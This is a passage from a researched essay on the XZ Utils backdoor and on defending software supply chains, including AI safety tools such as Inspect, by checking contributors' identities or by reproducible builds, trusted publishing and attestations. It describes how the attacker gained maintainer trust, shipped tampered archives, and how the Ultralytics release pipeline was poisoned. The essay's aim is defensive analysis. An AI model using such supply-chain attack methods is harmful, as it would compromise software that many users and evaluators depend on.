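The firm evidence concerns the Jia Tan account, which Collin has confirmed was used to make and sign both malicious archives. Someone could have hijacked the account, but Freund thought this unlikely because its owner had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024, and know of no case of the backdoor being used.

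It is reasonable to infer that the accounts that pressed Collin belonged to the same operation, because their email addresses appear nowhere else, even in data leaked from other websites, which is odd for real people. But Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. They also leave open whether Hans Jansen's patches were part of the plan.

The number of people involved is also uncertain. The XZ Utils list of authors now refers to Jia Tan and "the team behind him", but gives no evidence of a team. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by style, using features such as sentence length and tone. Two groups fitted the messages best, which could mean there were two writers. It could also mean there was one writer in two moods, because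 the more negative messages fell mostly into one group.

Some people have tried to work out Jia Tan's location from the time zones recorded in the commits. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits in a time zone that covers China and several of its neighbours, and 14 in zones further west. Two days later, Colomar reported a mistake because some of the exceptions seemed to come from Jia Tan reworking Collin's commits. Collin has suggested similar everyday explanations. The time zone is a setting on the commit author's computer, so anyone planning a long deception could choose it.

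Because the attack took patience and skill, Lins and colleagues speculated that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind it. Many people suspect a government, but no public evidence ties the account to one. According to Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026), nobody had identified the person or people behind the account as of July 2026.

### Which safety projects are exposed in the same way

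Xz-utils was a good target because a great deal of important software relied on it indirectly, while one tired volunteer looked after it and about ten people were active in its chat channel. Interest surged after the attack and Sam James, a Gentoo developer, became a supporting maintainer, but in early 2026 Tukaani still described the work as "mostly a single-person project".

The larger safety tools are better staffed than xz-utils was, though Inspect Evals was short of reviewers in 2025. A project in that position has good reason to welcome a reliable helper, as Collin did. Inspect's many dependencies may include a closer match to xz-utils, since a well-funded tool can still rely on software that one volunteer maintains.

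It is easier to show that people use these tools indirectly, since some receive NeMo Guardrails or Inspect only as part of other software. Few accounts can publish Inspect. Like an xz-utils archive, a Python package can differ from the code in its public repository.

Python users also lack the delay that limited the damage from xz-utils. PyPI does not hold new versions back for volunteers to try first, so people running safety tests could install a bad release of Inspect within hours.

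## The case for knowing who the contributor is

Lasse Collin gave a maintainer's powers to an account whose owner nobody has publicly identified. One response to the xz-utils attack is that projects should find out who people are before relying on them that much. Anyone can open an account in minutes, but it is much harder to fake a person whom other developers have met and worked with for years. A person with an established identity also has more to lose, because an employer can fire them, the police can look for them, and they can't easily come back under another name.

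A project could check identity at any of the four decisions about trust, but supporters of this view care most about who may accept changes and who may publish releases. Debian and the Linux kernel take work from strangers but check identity when someone wants lasting authority.

Both rely on PGP, a system in which each person has a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner signs files or messages with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the public key can check those signatures. A key doesn't prove who owns it, so people who know the owner sign the public key to confirm whose it is. The signatures on people's keys form a network called a web of trust.

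### From one package to all of Debian

Debian grants authority in stages. A newcomer usually starts by preparing a package and asking a Debian Developer, a full member of the project, to check and upload it.

After some of this work, the newcomer can apply to become a Debian Maintainer. They need a Developer's signature on their key, and they must agree to Debian's social contract, its free software guidelines and its rules for using the project's machines. They also need an advocate, a Developer who knows their work and will recommend them. Once accepted, the new Maintainer still needs a Developer's permission for each package they upload, and a Developer can take that permission back.

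A Debian Developer with upload rights can upload any package, so the checks are longer. The applicant again needs an advocate, as well as signatures from at least two Developers. An application manager then asks about Debian's principles and procedures and tests the applicant's technical skills, often using packages they have already worked on. The manager writes a report, and the Debian Account Managers make the final decision. The process can take months.

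Identity is only a small part of earning the right to upload any package. By the time an applicant gets that right, several members have seen their work, and the applicant may have spent a long time with rights over only a few packages. A careless or malicious Maintainer could directly damage only those packages.

### Developers instead of servers

In 2011, attackers broke into core systems of kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel's source code. Ryabitsev explains in the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* that the site's administrators have since assumed any server could be compromised at any time, so they want users to trust the developers and never the servers.

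The developer who makes an official release signs it with their own private key, and anyone who downloads it can check the signature against the developer's public key. An attacker who controlled the download server could change the code but could not produce a matching signature. A valid signature shows that the download is identical to what the developer signed. The signature is still valid if the developer's own copy is malicious, as Jia Tan's archives were.

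Users also need to know which keys are real, because anyone can make a key with a famous developer's name on it. The kernel project keeps a collection of its developers' keys. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* requires a new key to have at least one signature from a key already in the collection, so that a chain of signatures leads back to Linus Torvalds, who heads the project. The project encourages regular contributors to add their keys but doesn't require it.

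The kernel.org administrators reserve accounts for maintainers and high-profile developers, and *Getting a kernel.org account* tells applicants to get signatures from at least two people who already have one. A signature means "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity", not that the signer has checked a passport.

Developers who cannot meet in person can sign keys by video call. The signers must have met the applicant before or worked with them for some time. They confirm the applicant's identity by appearance or by talking about patches and discussions they have shared. The applicant also reads out the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. The instructions tell signers to insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes, because a place in the kernel's web of trust is valuable to attackers.

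### Passports or acquaintance

In October 2011, while setting up this system, kernel developers argued about what a signature should mean. In the mailing-list thread *kernel.org status*, Ts'o (2011) described certifying Torvalds's key after a phone call. Ts'o had never seen Torvalds's government ID, but recognised the way Torvalds talked and trusted the Linux Foundation, Torvalds's employer, to have checked the necessary documents. This made Ts'o far surer of Torvalds's identity than that of a Debian developer whose key someone had signed after glancing at an ID card at a conference.

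Another developer, Adrian Bunk, wanted a clear rule about whose signatures would get a key accepted. Gleixner (2011) answered that no set of signatures would be enough, not even a signature from Torvalds, because people build a web of trust through personal relationships and signatures only express those relationships. Brown reported in *Zack's Kernel News* that Torvalds took a similar view in a separate discussion after the break-in. Torvalds had checked a few signatures but relied more on reading the changes and emails and seeing whether people acted as expected.

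Bunk had a point too, because newcomers can prepare for a written rule and outsiders can check whether the project followed it. If trust depends on whom existing members know, people who live far away or work alone have a harder time joining. Kernel.org's current rules combine the two views by requiring a fixed number of signatures, each from someone who knows the applicant.

Some developers still use passports to verify each other's identity. Kleine-König (2025), in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, advertised a key-signing session at a conference in Nice and told participants to bring their key fingerprints on paper, a pen and a passport.

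### When old signatures stop counting

Kleine-König focused mainly on a technical weakness in the network. To sign a key, PGP reduces the data to a hash and signs the hash. Many older signatures use a hashing method called SHA-1. Researchers have since shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature on one could be passed off as a signature on the other. GnuPG, the most common PGP program, no longer treats SHA-1 as secure.

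Kleine-König warned that this affects the kernel's web of trust, because much of the community certified one another's keys long ago with methods that are now insecure. Developers sign pull requests with these keys, so the certifications also support trust in the code they send.

A program that ignores SHA-1 signatures treats two developers' keys as unconnected if no newer signatures link them, even if the developers still know each other.

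A few keys can make a large difference in a network like this. Suppose that Ana and Ben have signed each other's keys, and so have Ben and Carla. Ana and Carla have never met, so Ben's key is their only connection. If Ben's signatures stop counting, no chain connects Ana and Carla, even though their own signatures are still valid. Someone who has signed hundreds of keys at conferences may be the only connection for many people. Torvalds's key matters even more in the kernel's collection, because every chain has to lead back to it.

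The kernel's rule requires a chain of signatures from Torvalds to each key, so a key still qualifies after some signatures are lost, as long as one chain remains.

Repairing the network takes more work than updating software. A key's owner can replace their own outdated signature on it by extending the key's expiry date with a recent version of GnuPG. But everyone else who signed the key has to sign it again themselves, and some may have retired or lost their own keys.

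### The Linux Foundation's proposed replacement

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the kernel and many other projects, wants to replace this system. In October 2024, its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited the xz-utils attack when he asked members for a way to let developers prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database.

The existing network has two main faults, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the foundation developing the replacement. Everyone can see who has signed whose key, and much of the work is manual. Ryabitsev manages all the kernel developers' keys himself, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of smaller projects.

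In the new design, each person has a decentralized identifier, a permanent label that leads to a document containing their current public keys. If a key becomes outdated or someone steals it, the owner can replace it and keep the same identifier. By contrast, in a PGP web of trust, a new main key starts with no signatures.

Two people who know each other can exchange relationship credentials, which are signed statements that the relationship exists. These serve the same purpose as PGP key signatures, but each pair can use private identifiers, so outsiders do not automatically see the connection. Affinidi, a company building the system, writes in *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* that credentials would expire and that the person who issued one could revoke it.

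A project can also issue membership credentials to people it has accepted. The foundation lets each project set the conditions. OpenVTC's *Verifiable Trust Communities (VTCs)* gives the examples of requiring relationship credentials from at least three existing members, or a statement from someone who witnessed an in-person meeting with the applicant. Members could then show their credential to another project, which would decide how much weight to give it.

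A membership credential can count as a personhood credential if the issuer makes sure each real person gets only one. A contributor can use it with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This would let them prove that they are a real and unique person without giving their name.

In the hypothetical evaluation harness from earlier, the newcomer who fixed the comma bug might get a first credential from their employer. They might then meet three of the harness's maintainers at a conference and exchange relationship credentials with each. The project could then make the newcomer a member, and the maintainers of a sandbox project who had never heard of the newcomer could check that membership in seconds. Those maintainers would still have to decide whether the harness's maintainers were good judges of people.

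Affinidi calls the kernel's version of this system Linux ID. OpenVTC is open-source software meant to let any project set up its own version. Its command-line program, *The Trust Community CLI*, lets users create an identity, send and accept relationship requests, and collect credentials.

OpenVTC's developers also want to help projects tell people from AI agents, which can now write code, review it and chat much as a human contributor would. A personhood credential would help a project check whether a person is behind an account. It would not show who wrote the code, since a verified person can submit an agent's work or let an agent use the account. AI agents can also belong to a community alongside people, according to LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *OpenVTC*. The software that issues and accepts credentials for a member can be an AI agent too.

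### Before and after Prague

The foundation has made the project sound further along than it is. In *LF Member Summit 2026*, LF Decentralized Trust advertised a February 2026 session with the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman on how the new credentials "are being implemented" to replace the kernel's web of trust. Affinidi, whose chief executive Glenn Gore also spoke there, wrote afterwards that Linux ID was still being explored. The working group had not finished its specifications.

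In a trial that same week, about 200 people at a conference on human agency, rather than kernel developers, used a mobile app to connect and exchange credentials. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 connections between people and more than 250 between people and AI agents. Affinidi, which built the app, reported 251 connections between attendees and 148 relationship credentials. Its 251 may be the same connections that LF Decentralized Trust counted as being between people and AI agents. The trial showed that beginners could use the app, but with fewer credentials than attendees by Affinidi's count, it gave little idea of how a large network would work.

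Kernel maintainers discussed relationship credentials at a workshop at the end of the same week, according to ASML (2026), a Harvard laboratory whose staff drafted the specification. When Leemhuis posted the foundation's plans on the kernel developers' social network, someone asked whether this was just the 30-year-old PGP web of trust. Leemhuis answered that the new system was supposed to fix the old one's problems with automation and scale, but had not looked into whether it would.

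The foundation next aimed to have a version ready for maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. The day before, its developers had a 45-minute slot at a kernel conference in the same city. In the summary of that talk, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised to demonstrate that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt.

Neither meeting seems to have led to a public announcement that the kernel would adopt the new system. On 31 October, the kernel's keyring instructions still described only PGP, not Linux ID or OpenVTC. The new system has specifications and working software and has been through a trial, but it has no record yet of protecting a project, so the evidence about how identity checks work in practice still comes from PGP.

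### Identity, intent and long chains

An identity check does not show what someone intends to do. Gleixner, a kernel developer, came close to this objection in 2011, later on the day of the exchange with Bunk. He wrote that a signature from Torvalds would make it fairly certain who was using Bunk's key but would mean nothing else, and would not entitle Bunk to a kernel.org account.

Supporters can reply that they want more than a name. Debian looks at an applicant's work, and kernel.org asks for signers who have worked with the person. A known identity may also discourage some attacks, because attackers would expect investigators to look for them. The strength of that deterrent depends on who the attacker is and where they live.

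A second objection is that trust does not pass along a chain. A commenter called neilbrown (2025), in *Six degrees of separation*, gave the example of trusting one person's opinion on food and another's on music. Neither opinion is much help in judging whom those people in turn should trust. For software, neilbrown wanted developers to analyse and test all code on the assumption that it has bugs, no matter who wrote it.

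The problem exists even if the chain only has to establish identity. Frank Eigler objected in the 2011 thread that nobody can tell how carefully a stranger checked the people whose keys they signed, so identity was reliable only "one hop deep". Kletnieks (2011) replied that PGP software lets users mark a signer as untrustworthy or require several signatures from people they trust only partly. Kletnieks had marked three people in Europe as careless after they signed Kletnieks's key and admitted that they had made no real attempt to check it.

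If each signer is right about identity 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a chain of four signatures is entirely correct about 81% of the time. If two separate chains of that length lead to the same key, the chance that both contain a mistake is about 3%. But mistakes are often not independent, since a good fake passport could fool everyone at the same key-signing party.

Requiring several signatures helps most when the signers know the person from different places. Even a perfect chain of signatures would only establish who the person is, and maintainers would still need another reason to trust the person's code.

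### Privacy and pseudonyms

A public web of trust also reveals how its members are connected. The kernel's key collection includes diagrams of the signatures linking each developer to Torvalds. An attacker could use them to find out who knows whom and whose key would be most useful to steal.

The new credentials would let people keep relationships private and reveal only what a project needs to know. That would make outside checks harder. Anyone can follow a chain of PGP signatures and ask a signer about it, but someone who sees only a proof that an applicant has three relationships cannot tell who those three people are. A project could ask for their names, but that would give up some of the privacy.

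Strict identity rules can also exclude good contributors who use a pseudonym. In the 2011 thread, Bunk wrote that the kernel did not allow pseudonymous contributions. Kletnieks (2011) joked in reply that, as far as the kernel was concerned, the person everyone had seen at conferences was Andrew Morton, a well-known kernel developer, even if he turned out to be a fugitive called George Q. Smith.

On that view, a contributor needs a consistent identity that others know, but not a legal name. Personhood credentials could make this easier by letting people prove they are real while keeping a pseudonym. Someone would first have to issue the credentials, and Affinidi suggests employers, governments and the Linux Foundation. A volunteer who has no relevant employer and does not want to give their details to a government or foundation would have few options. Relationships are also easier to form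 for people who can travel. Kletnieks, who lived far from most other developers, estimated having met only about five people on the kernel list in person. Video calls help with distance but carry the risk of deepfakes.

### Stolen and lent credentials

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign as that developer. Readers of the 2011 thread raised this immediately, because attackers had recently compromised kernel developers' machines.

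To limit the damage from a stolen key, Ryabitsev recommends keeping the main key, which can create new keys and sign other people's, on storage that is normally disconnected from the computer. The key for everyday signing goes on a smartcard, a small device that signs data without letting the computer read the key. The Linux Foundation gives one free to anyone who has a kernel.org account or is listed as a kernel maintainer. If someone steals the everyday key, the owner can revoke and replace it without invalidating other people's signatures on the main key.

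These measures protect well against copying, but they do not help if the owner lends a credential or sells the use of it. That arrangement can continue until the credential expires or someone finds out and revokes it.

Reed and colleagues mention another problem for companies and open-source projects, the "North Korean developer" problem, in which workers get remote jobs under false or borrowed identities. An employer deceived this way could issue a real credential to the wrong person. Other projects would see a valid proof and have no reason to suspect the mistake. Asking for credentials from several unrelated issuers would make the deception harder but would also keep out more honest newcomers.

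### Would it have stopped Jia Tan?

The Linux Foundation cites the xz-utils attack to make its case, but the people building the system do not promise that it would have prevented the attack. Gore said, "it doesn't completely erase it, it just raises the cost."

Affinidi's article argues that corrupting someone with a long verified history is much harder than exploiting someone who built "a modest reputation over a short period". But it also says that Jia Tan spent nearly three years building that reputation. An attacker that patient could collect relationship credentials as well as accepted patches.

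Under the kernel's present rules, Collin could honestly have said that he had worked with Jia Tan, as he had for more than two years. Jia Tan had written the patches they discussed, and could easily have talked about them on a video call. Appearing on camera would have been harder. An operator who wanted to stay hidden might have refused and lost the chance, or might have sent someone else to pose as Jia Tan. If several people ran the account, they could have chosen one of them to appear. The call might therefore have stopped a cautious attacker or one working alone, but a well-funded group could probably have passed.

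Jia Tan may even have been on the way to meeting the kernel's conditions, since Collin had named the account in a patch to the kernel's list of maintainers. Under the current rules, a listed maintainer gets a kernel.org account without delay once enough trusted people have signed their key. Jia Tan would have needed one more signer besides Collin, and might have struggled to find one because no kernel developer had met them.

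Xz-utils had no such rules, and they would have been hard to apply there. With a single maintainer, the project could not have required relationship credentials from three existing members. It would have had to rely on credentials from other projects, and Jia Tan had contributed to some of those too. Collin was also looking for help, and a strict identity rule that might have kept Jia Tan out could have put off an honest helper as well.

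Personhood credentials might have been more useful against the accounts that pressed Collin to share control. If one person invented both Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, that person could not have obtained a separate credential for each. Collin could then have given less weight to complaints from accounts without one. But he could hardly have ignored those complaints completely, because most people who write to a mailing list about a bug would have no credential either. An organisation with enough staff could still have used a different real person for each account.

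After the attack, a verified identity might have given investigators somewhere to start, though a more private credential would have helped them less. A PGP signature made after a video call means at least two people have seen the owner's face. A personhood credential hides the owner's name by design, so investigators would need an issuer who had kept a record and was willing to share it.

Affinidi includes governments among the issuers it suggests, but the foundation calls Jia Tan most likely a state actor. If the foundation is right, the attacker might have been able to get real documents in a false name.

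Identity checks are also limited by whom they cover. Debian's rules already covered everyone who could upload packages on their own, but the backdoor still got into its unstable branch because Jia Tan helped write the software rather than package it for Debian. To close that gap with identity checks, Debian would have to extend them to the developers of thousands of outside projects, many of whom have never asked to be part of Debian.

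Inspect is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Many of its contributors work for UK AISI or organisations it deals with, so their colleagues probably know who they are. UK AISI could require the same of anyone who gets commit or release rights. It has much less influence over the maintainers of Inspect's 41 direct dependencies, who can publish new versions without its permission.

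## The case for checking the software instead of the person

UK AISI cannot choose who maintains Inspect's dependencies, but anyone can examine the packages the maintainers publish. Some security researchers and Linux developers therefore want projects to rely less on knowing who people are and more on checking the software they release.

Even a maintainer whose identity is certain can turn malicious, lose a password or give in to a threat. Because a package is a file, any number of strangers can examine the same copy without trusting its maintainer or each other. If they can all work out which source code it came from, they have a chance of catching a bad package in any of these cases. Contributors can keep their pseudonyms, and nobody has to travel to a conference to collect signatures. Honest maintainers benefit too, because there is less point in bribing or hacking someone who cannot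 slip hidden code into a release.

### Building the same package twice

Most people install software that someone else has built from source code. Building may mean compiling the code or, for much Python software, mainly packing it into a file. Whoever controls the build can add something that is not in the source, as the SolarWinds attacker did.

A reproducible build makes such an addition detectable. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the method, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate every specified output bit for bit. The software's authors or distributors specify the outputs and which features of the build environment matter. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, calls a reproducible build verified only if someone else has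 repeated it with the same result.

Debian checks its own packages by rebuilding them. When one of its machines builds a package, it also saves a .buildinfo file. According to the Debian Wiki, this file records the build environment so that others can recreate it. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes how a separate server uses the file to recreate that environment and build the package again. The server then compares the hash of its result with that of the package Debian distributes.

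Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists differences that its release team expects between the two machines, including the clock, the processor, the amount of memory, the kernel version and the order in which the disk returns files. A build that copies the current time into its output will fail the check even if the program works. Levsen's slide on common causes of failure lists "timestamps" six times before any other cause.

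A match is good evidence that the package was built from this source with these tools, but it is no evidence that the source is free of malicious code or bugs. If the comma fix in the hypothetical harness still turned "3,5" into 35, every rebuild would contain the same bug and the hashes would still match.

Build tools can also be compromised. Muto and Suzaki warn that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing, according to a summary of their paper in the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026). For example, if the original and rebuilding machines both install the same tampered compiler, they can produce the same tampered package. Muto and Suzaki propose recording which files a build opens, so that outsiders can check its tools and inputs without repeating the build.

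A match is also stronger evidence when several independent parties obtain it. Levsen, who presented Debian's rebuilding service, urged the audience to run their own servers and asked, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Five or six servers were rebuilding Debian packages by then. Before Debian installs a package, an experimental tool called repro-threshold can request signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders that they reproduced it. The installation fails if any of the package's dependencies lacks that confirmation.

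### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian had recommended reproducible builds since 2017. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Debian's software has blocked new packages from its testing branch, which later becomes the next stable release, if the rebuilding service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates to packages already in testing if the new versions are no longer reproducible.

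The rule is less strict than the announcement makes it sound. Packages already in testing that have never been reproducible can stay there for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers who could not fix a package to explain why and ask for an exception. Levsen regards 100% reproducibility as a political decision rather than a technical one, and suggested it as a possible goal for Debian 15.

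The percentage is the number of packages that passed divided by the total that passed or failed. In May, It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reported 23,731 passes and 414 failures among the packages in Debian testing that are the same for every type of processor, which gives 23,731 / (23,731 + 414), or 98.29%. The table shows the figures from Levsen's slides of 9 May, with the number of source packages that failed in brackets. The amd64 column covers packages built for ordinary PC processors.

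| Debian branch | Same for all processors | amd64 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (future Debian 14) | 98.3% (419) | 97.2% (512) |
| Unstable | 98.0% (515) | 97.6% (469) |
| Stable (Debian 13) | 91.7% (2,001) | 95.6% (803) |
| Security updates for Debian 13 | 82.9% (17) | 82.7% (15) |

Security updates had the lowest rates, which is unfortunate because people install them in a hurry. Each of those groups had fewer than a hundred source packages, though, so a few failures made a large difference.

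Reproducible Builds also runs a harsher test that deliberately varies the build conditions. In mid-2026, 36,485 packages in Debian testing passed it on amd64, or 95.4% of a total that includes packages that failed to build or download. Among packages that built and gave a clear result, 96.7% passed. Gevers considers the test of what Debian actually ships more relevant to users.

A high pass rate makes each failure more informative. The 2017 paper *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* describes a monitor that rebuilds every changed package and raises an alarm when the hashes differ. If timestamps set off that alarm for a tenth of untampered packages, people will soon ignore it. Volunteers could plausibly investigate all 414 failures. A package that used to match and no longer does is even more suspicious, so Debian has a good reason to block regressions before dealing with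 the older failures.

### Which source, though?

Under the definition, a builder can start from either a repository or an archive. Debian built xz-utils from Jia Tan's archive, so a rebuild could have reproduced the backdoor and the package could have passed the 2026 rule.

Lins and colleagues accept this, but argue that reproducible builds can expose hidden changes when combined with a transparency log, a public record that makes later tampering evident. For each release, the log would contain the hash of the published file and a reference to the exact version of the source. Anyone could download the file, rebuild it from the source named in the log and compare the two.

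For xz-utils, this would have worked only if the log had named a commit in the public repository. An archive made from that commit would not have contained the altered file, so the hashes would have differed. If the log had named the archive as the source, the check would have had the same gap. Somebody would also have had to run the check, preferably before Debian accepted the release.

The archive would have needed to be reproducible too, because even an honest archive made by hand can fail to match. Lins and colleagues suggest making these archives in an automated pipeline, with instructions that anyone can read in the repository, or having Linux distributions build directly from the repository. Neither suggestion works for a project without a public repository. They give the example of Postfix, a widely used mail server whose maintainer did not want to share code before releasing it.

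Python projects have a similar problem, since a package on PyPI does not have to match the public repository. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to match 2,984 popular Python packages to the commits they came from in *VCAligner*, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its report for July. The usual method looks for a version label in the repository. This seemed to work for 85% of the packages, but the rest left more than 10.3 million commits to audit. When the researchers compared file contents instead, the total fell below 65,000.

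The remaining differences were either files that existed only in the package or files whose contents had changed. The altered file in xz-utils would have been in the first group, along with many harmless generated files. A comparison like this leaves a much shorter list of files, which someone still has to review.

Other researchers have looked for signs of the backdoor in the build or the finished program. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes giving each stage of a build access only to the files it needs. Compiling a library should not normally require test data, but the xz-utils backdoor depended on the build using it. Under this restriction, the build could not have put the backdoor into the library, even from the tampered archive.

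*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could spot the backdoor in the compiled library. The researchers gave GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini the differences between versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. Each model summarised the changes, then classified both sets of summaries as malicious or harmless. GPT-5 classified both sets correctly, while GPT-5 mini recognised the attack in GPT-5's summaries but not in its own. The result is encouraging, but the attack was already well known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Testing one known backdoor also doesn't measure how often the method would raise false alarms on legitimate releases.

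### Publishing without a permanent password

A project can check its source carefully and still lose control of its releases if someone steals the credential for publishing them. Many projects have used an API token, which lets whoever holds it publish until somebody revokes it. With trusted publishing, the project instead tells PyPI which build pipeline may publish, such as one automated job in one GitHub repository. When that job runs, PyPI checks its identity with GitHub's help and issues a credential that soon expires, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

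The pipeline can also produce a provenance attestation, which users and investigators can check later. SLSA's format for these records includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of dependencies (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). Many projects sign the records with Sigstore, a service that gives the signer a temporary key linked to an existing online identity and records the signature in a public log. Because the key is temporary, signers don't have to protect it for years, the way kernel developers must with their PGP keys.

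Ultralytics, a Python project for computer vision, already used trusted publishing when an attacker compromised it in December 2024. The attacker published four malicious versions in two rounds, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*.

Ultralytics' own approved pipeline published the first round of malicious packages, so they had valid attestations. A user who checked only for a valid attestation would have installed the malicious code.

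The attestations did help investigators by showing that the attacker had not used a stolen API token in this round, so the malicious code must have been in the repository or been added during the build. Investigators then found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that the pipeline reused from earlier runs. An independent rebuild from the repository, without that cache, would have produced a different package. If Ultralytics' builds were normally reproducible, that difference could have revealed the attack.

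In the second round, the attacker used an API token that the pipeline could still access, perhaps one left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, so investigators could easily recognise the tampering, but nothing stopped users from installing the packages. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once installation tools remember where a project's packages should come from and can notice when attestations are missing.

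Ultralytics could release software more safely through trusted publishing, but its old token still allowed releases by the less safe method. This simple oversight had serious consequences. PyPI's staff later planned work on tokens that sit unused while a project publishes by the newer method.

PyPI advised projects to avoid shared caches in release builds, pin build dependencies to exact versions and hashes, and refuse files that reviewers cannot read. The last recommendation would have been hard for xz-utils to follow, because its tests need damaged files. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects keep the commands for generating such files and run them at the start of each test, so that reviewers can read the commands.

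### Modules that people have reviewed

Enyedi also proposes a repository of human-certified modules. Reviewers and automated tools would examine these reusable pieces of software before certifying them. Each module would come with a record of its origin and an explicit description of how other software may use it. Developers and AI agents would then build programs from certified modules instead of any package they could find.

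Enyedi proposes this architecture without offering evidence from a working repository. In the paper's comparison table, Enyedi rates the proposal "Strong" on both provenance and certification, but those ratings describe what the design is meant to achieve. The closest existing example in the table is Azure Verified Modules, Microsoft's collection of components for setting up cloud services, which Enyedi rates strong on certification but only partial on provenance.

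A certified collection is attractive for AI-written software because an agent can add a dependency in seconds, and the collection would limit it to software that somebody had looked at. Enyedi also considers mathematical proofs of correctness, but regards them as too expensive for most modules. The seL4 operating-system kernel, the main success he discusses, had roughly 10,000 lines of code.

Human review also takes a lot of work, which is partly why Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations. Reviewers for a general repository would have far more to check, and they would need to recheck each module when it changed. If they fell behind, users would have to choose between an old certified version and a newer, uncertified one with a security fix.

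Certification also makes character matter again, because users would depend on the reviewers' skill and honesty. But the reviewers could work for an organisation separate from the project, and others could check their decisions. A delay for review might have helped with xz-utils even if the reviewers had missed the backdoor, since Freund discovered it five weeks after the first bad release.

### Python packages, containers, data and weights

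Rebuilding a Python safety tool from source cannot yet give the same assurance as rebuilding a Debian package. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python has no agreed way to make builds reproducible. Packages do not record where their source code came from. The main format for finished packages has a place to list the build tools, but the format for source archives does not.

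This also affects packages written entirely in Python. They may need no compiling, but a program still assembles them, and an attacker who has compromised that program can use it to add malicious code. Recording the build software would have some value even without an exact rebuild, because users could identify packages built with a tool later found to be compromised.

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages with two automated tools, macaron and oss-rebuild. About two-thirds of the releases could be rebuilt. Most failures happened because the tools could not identify the source or recreate the environment. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published package, or roughly one in ten and one in eight of all the releases, including those that could not be rebuilt.

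These rates are a poor measure of how many packages contain malicious code. Debian builds its packages on its own machines and records the environment, while PyPI accepts packages that publishers have built almost anywhere. So many mismatches are harmless that an alarm for every different hash would be useless.

Dietrich and colleagues wrote daleq4py, a program that uses explicit rules to decide which differences do not matter. Among rebuilds from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's. It also records the steps behind each decision so an engineer can check them. This is a sensible compromise for Python, but users must also trust the rules, because a rule that ignores too much could hide a real change.

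Cannon would like companies that already rebuild packages for their own use to tell PyPI when their rebuilt files match the published ones. PyPI could then show which company had reproduced a file, and installation tools could prefer such files. Cannon wants this to be a perk, whereas Debian has made reproducibility a condition of entry. Cannon's choice is understandable while most Python packages would fail, but attackers can avoid an optional check by choosing projects that don't use it.

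Someone should also rebuild the software soon after release. Reproducible Builds' July report summarised work by Nanni, Malka and colleagues on 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds still matched, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed rebuilds. A safety researcher who wants to recheck an old evaluation could have the same trouble, even if nobody has tampered with the software.

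Sandboxes often use a container image, a packaged file system with the programs a test needs. An image may contain Debian packages that came from archives, which came from several repositories. Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* notes that there is no specified way to look up the source of a container image. Thoroughly checking an image could therefore mean tracing and rebuilding every layer of software inside it.

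Some projects have shown that containers can be reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' June report, the container for Debian's unstable branch had become fully reproducible. The same report summarised a paper by Bastin and Galowicz on DevGuard, a security project that builds its images separately on GitHub and on servers hosted for the German government, then compares the hashes. They argue that this protects against tampering during a build better than an attestation alone. The first round of the Ultralytics attack supports their argument, because the attestation was valid but a separate build without the poisoned cache could have revealed the tampering. A sandbox project could do the same if it fixed the version of everything it installed, since an image that fetches the latest packages can change from one day to the next without any attack.

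Datasets are easier to keep unchanged but harder to verify. A project can publish a dataset's hash so users can confirm they have the same file. But if someone had typed the village's population as 1520 instead of 1250, every copy would still match the hash, and the harness would mark the right answer wrong. Rebuilding the dataset doesn't help when the questions and answers were written by hand. Enyedi mentions existing certificates for data archives, such as CoreTrustSeal, but these cover how an institution manages and preserves its data, not the code that uses it.

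Some guardrail libraries also rely on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A hash can show that a user downloaded the published weights, and an attestation can record which pipeline uploaded them. An outsider trying to reproduce the weights would need the training data, the code and enough computing power, and small differences in hardware could still prevent an exact match. Users can check even less when a harness grades answers with a commercial model, because the company runs the model on its own servers and users never receive a file they could hash.

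## The case for holding the submitter responsible, and the case for refusing AI work

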